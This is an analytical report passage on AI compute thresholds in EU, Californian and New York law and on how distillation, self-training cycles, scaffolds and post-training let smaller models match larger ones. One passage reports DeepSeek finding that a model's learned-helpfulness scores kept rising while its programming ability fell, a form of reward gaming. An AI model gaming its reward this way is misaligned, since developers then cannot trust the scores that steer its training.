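A teacher's size may matter less than what it is good at. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter specialist taught a student of the same size better than a 14-billion-parameter teacher did. Students also picked up their teachers' weaknesses. One specialist had become very good at its target task but much worse at others, and its student followed the same pattern. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped in most settings but did little on three reasoning tasks, including one on spotting formal fallacies. A stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage on those tasks.

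The largest gains come from narrow tasks. In *DecisionRank* (2026), which trains models to rank search results, a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 39.7 to about 64 on one benchmark, whichever of three teachers it learned from. But a student can also get closer to a flawed teacher without getting better at the task, as *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows mathematically.

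These limits make a student a poor general substitute for its teacher, but they do little to reduce the risk if someone wants it for one dangerous task. When a teacher is above the threshold, regulators still have some influence over its students, because regulators can require the developer to test the teacher and control who uses it. This is harder with R1's students, because training R1 itself took only about a third of the compute set by the European threshold.

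### Models that learn from their own answers

A model can improve without a stronger teacher if it can produce better answers than it normally gives. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models wrote programming puzzles and possible solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the models on the solutions that worked when run in a Python interpreter. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than switching to the largest would have, which implies a CEG above 22. The comparison favors the fine-tuned model, since the baseline had no fine-tuning for programming. In other work, a model improved at answering questions by training on its own outputs, which were selected by agreement between its answers instead of by an interpreter.

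Repeating this process gives iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference compute to get better answers from a model, and distillation then trains the model to give similar answers without the extra compute. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, which Toby Ord describes in his Forethought essay:

1. A neural network looks at a Go position and estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move and how likely the current player is to win.
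2. A tree search calls the network thousands of times per move to look ahead. This combination plays much better than the network alone. It plays 25,000 games against itself.
3. Further training brings the network's move estimates closer to those of the search, and its winning chances closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides a new search, which plays better still, and the cycle starts again.

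After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. It played 29 million games over 40 days and more than a thousand cycles before it stopped improving. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

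The two ratings show that a network can absorb only part of the strength that search provides. The final network could play like a professional while evaluating each position only once, an ability it had learned from games that took far more compute per move. But most of the program's superhuman strength still came from inference, since a gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

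### Ord's argument about language models

Ord suggests that the same cycle might work for language models. A developer would start with a model such as GPT-4o, have it reason at great length or make many calls to it, and then train a new model to produce the final answers without the intermediate steps. The new model would be more capable than the original at the same size, with no extra inference compute per answer. The developer would then amplify the new model in the same way to get still better answers, and train the next model on those.

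Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model from earlier sections wants 10 billion tokens of improved answers per cycle and generates 100 tokens for each one it keeps. Each cycle takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP for generation and 6 × 10^21 for training on the kept tokens. If both count toward the European threshold, about 44 cycles would bring the model from 10^24 FLOP to the threshold. If only training counts, the same 44 cycles would raise the total by about a quarter.

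Ord also describes a less radical use of synthetic data, in which a reasoning model writes proofs, programs or carefully edited essays for pre-training a new and larger model. Thresholds would be easier to apply in this case, because developers could resume scaling up pre-training and the new models would exceed the threshold through their pre-training compute.

Language models have so far completed only part of the full cycle. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on filtered solutions from an earlier version of the model, which resembles one cycle, but R1 still needs its long reasoning. It averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. Student models that copy such reasoning also have to write it out for every question, so training has taught them to use inference compute well but hasn't removed the need for it.

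Boizard and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the missing step. They trained student models on a mix of reasoning examples and short answers. When reasoning examples made up less than half of the mix, the students improved substantially at maths and still answered briefly. Above half, they switched to long reasoning for everything. Some of the benefit of reasoning can therefore be trained into the weights, at least for small students with a much larger teacher.

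### What could stop the cycle

Most work that people want from a language model has no clear test of success like the rules that decide who won a game of Go. DeepSeek found that its checks worked well for short, definite answers but not for long or open-ended writing. When it trained a model using scores from a second model that had learned to rate helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the first model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used such scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training.

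Verifier errors do more harm in a repeated training cycle than in a single use, because the wrong answers a verifier accepts become training data for the model that writes the next batch. If a model is right 1% of the time, filtering its answers with the imperfect verifier from the section on repeated sampling would leave a training set that is about half wrong.

Loss of variety could also stop the cycle. Sampling and search help only if a model's attempts differ, and training on filtered answers favours whatever approach already succeeds most often. After a few cycles, the attempts may be so alike that none is better than the rest. Yue and colleagues found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, so sampling alone would offer it at most about ten points of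 improvement to learn from on that test.

Finally, the model may be too small to learn everything its amplified version can do. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when the network could no longer get better at predicting the results of its own search. Ord accepts that language models might plateau quickly too, or might need rapidly growing numbers of parameters, which would raise training compute and make the threshold relevant again. In DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer, and their maths hardly improved. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues suggesting that a model below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity.

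### Indirect evidence from model sizes and prices

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that AI companies are in a position to run this cycle. He compared the size of models with the size that would have made the best use of their training compute, and found that the ratio falls to 0.58 of its value each year, halving about every 15 months. Developers are training the models on correspondingly more text. Smaller models take less compute to run, which helps with both generating synthetic data in bulk and serving millions of customers, so either purpose could explain the trend.

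Part of the apparent shrinking could also come from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, because Ruiloba Portilla counts only the parameters these models use on each token. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for the compute used to train R1's base model would have been about 166 billion parameters. The model uses 37 billion per token, less than a quarter of that, but has 671 billion in total, about four times the best size. The total is probably the better guide to how much a model can learn from its own improved answers.

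His second piece of evidence is the falling cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. For each of several scores on the index, he tracked the cheapest model to reach it and fitted a trend. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the better-fitting trends was 32,000-fold, but leaving out one score level reduced it to 27-fold. That level included o1, which was very expensive and used a great many tokens, so almost any later model looked cheap by comparison. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

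Even a reliable figure for these price trends would not measure what a developer spends to improve its best model. The trends track what companies charge customers, rather than what the companies spend, for a level of performance that some model has already reached. To improve its best model through this cycle, a developer needs answers better than that model normally gives, which means paying for a lot of inference at the frontier. Cheaper tokens reduce that cost too, but the amount saved can't be inferred from the falling price of last year's performance.

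Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions are clearly in place but acknowledges that his data cannot show whether any company is running the cycle. Neither trend is evidence that a company is doing so. Better evidence would be a series of same-sized models, each trained on its predecessor's amplified answers, in which each model outperformed the last when limited to brief answers. A company could produce such a series without disclosing it, and Ord thinks outsiders might not learn of it until the company released the result.

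## When a model below the line matches one above it

Developers rarely stop at one enhancement. They may train a model to reason, connect it to tools and then have it combine several attempts at a question. Effective compute puts all of this into one figure by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of each enhancement:

effective compute = training compute × gain 1 × gain 2 × ...

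The term is older than reasoning models. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 forecast of AI progress to mean counting better training algorithms as extra compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and reasoning training brings a gain of 10, the central estimate for early reasoning models. On the maths and science tasks where that gain holds, the model should perform like an ordinary one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. On a task where the gain is 1, its effective compute is still 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a scaffold has a gain of 5 on the same maths and science tasks, it raises effective compute there to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the Californian threshold, but only if the two gains are independent.

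### Testing whether gains are independent

The gains from two enhancements are independent if, for example, a scaffold multiplies effective compute by 5 whether or not the model has had reasoning training. Often the gains overlap because both enhancements correct the same mistakes. A model that has learned to get a sum right the first time gains nothing from a second try. Enhancements can also reinforce each other, as when reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long answers.

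Testing whether two enhancements are independent requires four scores: the plain model's, its score with each enhancement alone, and its score with both. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, multiplying the enhancements' compute-equivalent gains is the same as adding their points, so two independent enhancements worth 8 and 5 points should be worth 13 together.

Few researchers publish all four scores, but *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) provides enough data to work them out. Most of the researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news information. The paper describes how the company turned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which could already reason and follow instructions, into a model for professional work. The company trained it further on new text, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning.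 The researchers then tested the original and the new model with a method they call fusion, in which the model writes three candidate answers and a fourth call reads them and writes the final one.

| Average score on four groups of tests | One answer | Fusion, four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Fusion added 6.1 points to the original model but only 2.0 after the further training. The training alone added 6.8, so if the two gains had simply added up, the final score would have been 78.0 instead of 73.9. The 100% ceiling explains little of the shortfall. If each enhancement had multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor whether or not the other was used, the final score would still have been about 77.

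Doubling the calls from four to eight did not improve scores on four of the five groups of tests where Chen and colleagues tried it. The best candidate kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but the model could not turn the extra ones into a better final answer. Fusion recovered about 40% of the difference between an average candidate and the best one, and choosing with a reward model recovered about 15%.

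The company has an interest in this result, because it supports the case for training one's own model instead of paying for extra inference on someone else's. The gain from adding fusion to the trained model also varied widely around the average, from 1.4 to 8.8 points depending on the test, and was largest on tax questions that an outside firm, Vals AI, had graded. The gains from training and fusion overlap on these tests, but the overlap could be smaller for enhancements that have less in common, such as reasoning training and a web browser.

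### The SaferAI forecast

The most ambitious attempt to combine gains is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. They wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes after its weights leak or its developer publishes them, when other people can keep adding new enhancements for years. Their March 2024 write-up is a draft, and they warn that it contains a lot of guesswork.

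They started mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues and worked in three steps:

1. They reduced each published gain to a guess at its value on an "average task". As a rough rule, a technique that helped with only one of five kinds of task counted for a fifth of its gain.
2. They sorted the techniques into five categories and combined those within each category. Each new technique's gain got an exponent between 0 and 1 for how well it adds to earlier ones. Toolformer's gain of 7, for example, got an exponent of 0.3 because it overlaps with WebGPT, so it contributed 7^0.3, or 1.8.
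3. They ranked the five category totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them with a single constant, M:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

All the categories multiply fully when M is 1, and only the largest counts when M is 0. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 and found that the total grew by about one order of magnitude a year. The table gives their growth rates for other values of M. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

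| M | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Time for a 10-fold gain | Total gain by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 20 months | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 15 months | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 2,400,000 |

The totals are hard to believe. Lifland and colleagues say that no set of enhancements could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the gain on that task to less than 10,000, but their preferred setting implies a larger gain for an average task. The total for fine-tuning data also seems to contain a mistake. It jumps from 30 to 134 when they add a technique with an exponent of zero, which should change nothing. Without the jump, the overall total at M = 0.6 would be about 19,000.

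Inference compute inflates the figures too. The largest gains from verifiers and scaffolds come with 100 to 200 times the usual inference compute, and combining the two would multiply those increases as well. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold inference compute constant. They expected the resulting overestimate to roughly cancel the gains they had missed, but had no data to check this.

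Lifland and colleagues' main evidence for a high M was one result on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. The scaffolds ReAct and LATS added 9 and 39 points separately and 49 together, so their gains of about 4x and 400x combined to slightly more than their product. The researchers had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, and they were not certain they had read the published results correctly. The Thomson experiment suggests a lower M. Fusion added 6.1 points alone but 2.0 on top of training, which corresponds to an exponent of about a third with a linear conversion.

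Whether the model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls above or below the Californian threshold depends on the exponent. A second gain of 5 raises its effective compute to 2.5 × 10^26 with full multiplication, 1.3 × 10^26 with an exponent of 0.6, and 8.5 × 10^25 with the exponent from the Thomson experiment.

The growth rate also looks high against a broader estimate by one of the same people. In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland's best guess for all software progress, including better pre-training, is about 6.3-fold a year, so post-training enhancements alone are very unlikely to have produced 10-fold growth.

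### Catching up with an old model or a current one

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^24 FLOP and another with 10^25. If the smaller one gets an enhancement worth a factor of 10 and the larger one gets nothing, they should perform equally well. If both get it, the outcome depends on how the gain changes with scale. Writing f(C) for the gain of a model with training compute C,

remaining gap = (10^25 × f(10^25)) / (10^24 × f(10^24))

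If one model starts with 10 times the effective compute of another and both gain by the same factor, the gap stays 10-fold. If the larger model gains 20-fold and the smaller one 10-fold, the gap grows to 20-fold. It narrows only if the smaller model gains by a larger factor.

A regulator might care about either comparison. If some ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping a novice make a toxin, the threshold fails once a model below it matches the older model that first worried legislators, even if newer models above the line have moved further ahead. But if the aim is to pick out the most capable models for closer inspection, only the comparison with current models matters, and the threshold works as before if models on both sides of it improve equally.

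Lifland and colleagues collected scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, that allow both comparisons for one pair of models. They estimate training compute at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, on either side of the European threshold. Reflexion is a scaffold that has the model review its failed attempts before trying again. The gains are calculated from the slope of the S-curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to plain models.

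| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-4 score | Gain for GPT-3.5 | Gain for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 79 | – | – |
| Reflexion | 68.1 | 91.0 | 5 | 7 |
| LATS | 86.9 | 94.4 | 49 | 19 |

With LATS, GPT-3.5 scored well above plain GPT-4, but GPT-4 with LATS scored higher still. LATS seems to have helped the smaller model more and Reflexion the larger one, but the uncertainty is too great to be sure. Plain GPT-4's score of 79 is an average of four published scores that range from 67 to 87. Depending on which is right, the gain from LATS for GPT-4 could be anywhere from 6 to 66. At 87, plain GPT-4 would tie with GPT-3.5 using LATS.

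In an online comment, Scher gives a similar example from newer models. Qwen3-8B scored 28 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the older Qwen2.5-72B scored 29. If Alibaba trained the smaller model on 36 trillion tokens and the larger on 18 trillion, training took about 1.7 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. On those figures, the newer model nearly matched one trained with 4.5 times as much compute, partly because of reasoning training and partly, no doubt, because of better pre-training data. The example doesn't show how a 72-billion-parameter model would perform with the same improvements.

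### One trained model against larger rivals

With Thomson, a smaller developer caught up with current models on at least some tasks. The further training took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25. The chip time cost under $450,000, although the whole project cost about $40 million. These figures exclude Alibaba's work on the original model, Qwen3.5. Because Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters on each token, Alibaba would have needed to train it on about 94 trillion tokens for the combined compute to reach the threshold, so Thomson is very probably below it. Google and Anthropic have not published the training compute of the two rivals in the table, although Chen and colleagues think the strongest model they tested is much larger than Thomson.

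| Task | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work as an agent | 70.6 | 85.7 | 55.5 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 94.0 | 97.4 | 98.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 57.4 |

Thomson matched the best rival on legal work and long documents. It got slightly worse at coding, which Thomson Reuters had not tried to improve, and finished 17 points behind Opus 4.8. The training helped a great deal on long documents, but its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on coding was below 1. The company designed the reinforcement learning around legal research and similar work, so the legal results show what a developer can achieve by targeting a narrow set of tasks.

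Extra tokens can also close some of these gaps. Goemans and colleagues cite tests in which the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They consider Gemini 3 the better model overall. Again, there is no published figure for Gemini's training compute, so the gap can't be converted into FLOP.

The comparison with current models assumes that anyone can apply the same enhancement to the larger model, which is true of a free scaffold but not of private data. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that depend on restricted resources, such as classified files or unpublished data on pathogens. Thomson is a commercial example. In blind comparisons on legal questions, legal experts preferred Thomson with its licensed legal databases 57% of the time and Thomson with only a news search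 24% of the time. On general questions, they slightly preferred the version without the databases. An organisation with the right data could therefore keep an advantage that a rival with ten times the training compute can't copy, but only in its own field.

### The best scores at each level of training compute

Individual pairs are easy to pick to suit an argument. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked instead at about 7,000 models, most of them open-weight models that someone had fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, their estimates were:

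| Test | Score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (a mix of hard language tasks) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56.3% |
| MATH level 5 (the hardest competition problems in MATH) | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues used the top 2% because the single best score can be misleading. One model built on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH level 5. The next best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but they note that odd results like this can come from test questions leaking into the training data. A regulator who looked only for the smallest model to match a large one would find many such cases.

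Zhang and colleagues tested how fast post-training was raising the limit by fitting a curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, between 2024 and early 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The curves also remained accurate for models released as late as March 2026, except on maths. If post-training had added another factor of ten every year on those four tests, models with the same pre-training compute should have scored well above the old curves. This is the best evidence against the SaferAI growth rate, but Zhang and colleagues ran every model through one standard set of tests, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of tools, elaborate scaffolds or heavy use of inference.

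On maths, by contrast, the best scores kept rising, mainly among models with the most training compute, while models with less compute improved little. Post-training progress therefore seems to have widened the gap on maths. In a second analysis, based on parameters instead of FLOP, the measured advantage of a larger model also grew. Over the period of the data, it tripled on MATH level 5 and went from nothing to substantial on MMLU-Pro. Newer models also had better pre-training, so post-training can't explain all of the change.

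Small models caught up on maths in that second analysis, which at first seems to contradict this, but they did so partly because developers now train them for so long. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH level 5. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens takes 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a quarter of the European threshold. Small models still trail on tests of knowledge, and the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training has little to add on these tests, because models straight from pre-training already come close to the best post-trained scores.

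Zhang and colleagues also found that the best post-trained scores rose quite consistently with compute, whereas among models straight from pre-training, one with more compute often scored lower than one with less. This supports the use of thresholds, because compute predicts how well a model can perform after post-training better than it predicts how well the model performs before it. However, taking compute into account improved predictions only modestly. Averaged over the six tests, a curve based on compute was off by 2.2 percentage points in the share of later models it covered, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6.

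Among models from the leading companies with known or estimated training compute, scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but scores on MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition did not. Many of these models may be close to the ceiling on MATH. Even so, a compute threshold can't separate more capable models from less capable ones on a test where nearly all of them do well.

### The cost of using a smaller model

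Suppose a model below the European threshold needs 30 times as many tokens as a model at the threshold to do equally well. This assumption is roughly in line with the exchange rates researchers have measured over a single order of magnitude.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 300,000 | 10,000 |
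| Inference compute per answer | 6 × 10^16 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP |

The smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training and uses an extra 5.4 × 10^16 on each answer. Dividing the first number by the second gives the point at which it has lost its saving:

9 × 10^24 / 5.4 × 10^16 ≈ 170 million answers

The result depends strongly on the number of tokens per answer. If the smaller model needed a million, it would lose its saving after about 46 million answers. If it needed fewer than 31,600, it would also use less compute on each answer, so it would never lose the saving. The same would be true if it needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the larger model, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in its comparison, provided the two models differed in size as much as these do.

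The calculation leaves out attention, which takes little compute for 30 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens but a lot for a single chain of 300,000. If the smaller model had 80 layers, each 10,240 numbers wide, attention over one long chain would more than triple its inference compute. The break-even point would fall to around 45 million answers, unless the developer used a form of attention that needs less compute.

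Computations that use the same number of FLOP can also cost different amounts of money. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. If chips are improving faster at inference than at arithmetic in general, the smaller model's extra tokens will cost less than one would expect from their FLOP.

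None of this is much of an obstacle for one determined user. Generating ten thousand answers with the smaller model takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about three weeks on a single Nvidia A100 at full speed. The larger model would save most of that time, but somebody would first have to train it, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP more than training the smaller one. If the smaller model's weights are public, the user doesn't have to train that model either. The user's success then depends on whether extra inference can produce the right answer at all, and whether the user can recognise it.

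A company that answers 100 million questions a day would pass the break-even point in less than two days, so it has a commercial reason to train the larger model regardless of the law. In a simple formula from Epoch AI, an AI system's output is proportional to I × T^c, where T is training compute, I is total inference compute and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces. When c is 1, an equal split between training and inference gives the most output. A company with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total would get three times as much output from an equal split as from using 10^24 for training and 10^25 for inference.

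Enhancements built into the weights are therefore best suited to mass deployment below the threshold. With a single answer per question, Thomson slightly outscored the original Qwen model with fusion at about a quarter of the inference cost, and that saving applies to every question. A company serving millions of people with a model below the line is more likely to rely on reasoning training and distillation than on long searches, which remain affordable for someone who needs only a few thousand answers.

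## What the rules count, and proposals to change them

Running a model to answer users' questions does not add to its training compute. But the European rules count some inference, because developers now use models to write training data. The counting rules therefore determine which of the techniques described so far can push a model over a threshold.

### What enters the European total

The AI Act leaves most of what counts as training compute open to interpretation. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, describes it as the computation used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 give the details. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines don't bind providers. But the Commission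 bases its enforcement on them, and it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for fines.

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly contributes to updating its weights. The table shows how this rule applies to the main techniques.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
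| Reinforcement learning | Yes, because it updates the weights |
| Writing private synthetic data | Yes, including answers the developer discards |
| Writing synthetic data that anyone can access | Optional |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Optional |
| Training a reward model or value network | Optional |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Optional |
| Inference by users | On neither of the Commission's lists |

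The Commission doesn't list reinforcement learning by name, but the compute for a model's attempts during it presumably counts, including the failed ones. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

Compute used for users' inference doesn't count toward the training total because it isn't training and happens after deployment. But if a developer trained on its users' conversations, the model's replies would be private synthetic data, and the compute that produced them might count. The guidelines don't address this case.

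Under the rule on private data, a developer that trains a model on the model's own improved answers has to count the compute used to generate them. The training cycle in the example two sections ago would therefore reach the European threshold after about 44 rounds. If the developer published the data, it could leave this compute out. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The exemption makes sense for a company that collects text from the web, but it also gives developers a reason to publish their own data sets. Few would want to give rivals their best training data, so the loophole may not matter much.

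The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run, including work after release, as development of the same model. A provider therefore can't reset the compute count by calling an update a new model. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold should keep tracking the total, and should notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

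Providers may estimate compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to faster, less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the count.

The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which applies from 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes changes that include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. None of these changes alters the compute threshold or the method of counting. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025. The later year is probably an error. However,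 the Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when necessary, so a developer close to the threshold should check for a newer version.

### Distillation and changes by other companies

The developer of a student model counts the compute used to train the student and to generate any private training answers with the teacher, but can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the student starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the total would include the estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used for the base model, but not the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train the teacher's base model.

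Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the rules differently, saying that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it did. This has some support when one company makes both, because the Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider may develop a single model. But the Commission also lets providers leave out the larger model's compute, even when the two count as the same model. A company that distils its own flagship could therefore defend either position. If another company trained the larger model, leaving out that model's compute seems clearly right.

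Different rules apply when one company changes another's model. The company making the change becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such cases are exceptional and that the high threshold lets most developers adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document the change, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the full duties apply.

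The European Commission chose a third because it expects a change of that size to alter a model significantly. It gives no evidence that smaller changes don't. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero added less than 1% to the FLOP count, by the estimate in the section on reasoning, and multiplied the AIME score by five. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, the modification would have been far below the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

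If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to further train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. That is less than a third of the original training compute if Alibaba trained the model on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens, which seems likely. But it is about 14 times the fallback threshold, so Thomson Reuters has a strong incentive to estimate the original compute.

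Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider stays responsible when someone else makes a smaller modification, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name or trademark. If that is right, Thomson Reuters would be responsible for its model in the EU because the model carries its name, regardless of how much compute the modification used. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's FAQ, which mentions only the one-third rule.

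### An accounting example

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What happens after pre-training | Training compute | European threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Reinforcement learning with 10% as much compute | 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| Reinforcement learning with an equal amount | 1.6 × 10^25 | Above |
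| Reinforcement learning with 10%, then 10^25 FLOP of inference by users | 8.8 × 10^24 | Below |

The developer can use up to 25% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training before the total reaches the threshold. The inference in the last row amounts to 50 trillion tokens, but it could be a thousand times more without changing the total. Given the 30% margin of error, a model with an estimated total of 8.8 × 10^24 could have taken 1.1 × 10^25, so the model in the second row could be over the threshold.

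The third row describes a plausible case. Toby Ord estimates in a GovAI report that post-training for xAI's Grok 4 used about 10^26 FLOP, roughly as much as its pre-training. On that estimate, the post-training alone used about ten times the European threshold.

Generating synthetic data can also use up the remaining 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the second row. If the developer keeps one generated token in ten for further training, it reaches the threshold after generating 4.6 trillion tokens. If it also publishes everything it generates, it can generate 20 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, because only the training on the kept tokens counts, not the generation.

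The total can also cross the threshold without making anyone clearly responsible. If a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the original model, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25. But the second company's compute is only 31% of the original model's, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule, and the first company never exceeded the threshold itself. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third rule is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the change was significant.

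### California and New York

California's SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or inference by users, so it's unclear whether compute used to generate training data counts. The model in the example would be well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations in every row.

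New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly included models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the distillation clause shows how a legislature might deal with the issue but may not reflect what New York now requires.

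Such a clause would miss most of the distilled models in this field, at least if it counted only the cost of distillation. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would have cost less than $2,000. A cost limit has the same weakness as a FLOP limit when the technique is this cheap.

### Criteria other than compute

The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model falls short, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's expected tool use and context length. The provider's duties continue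 while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption.

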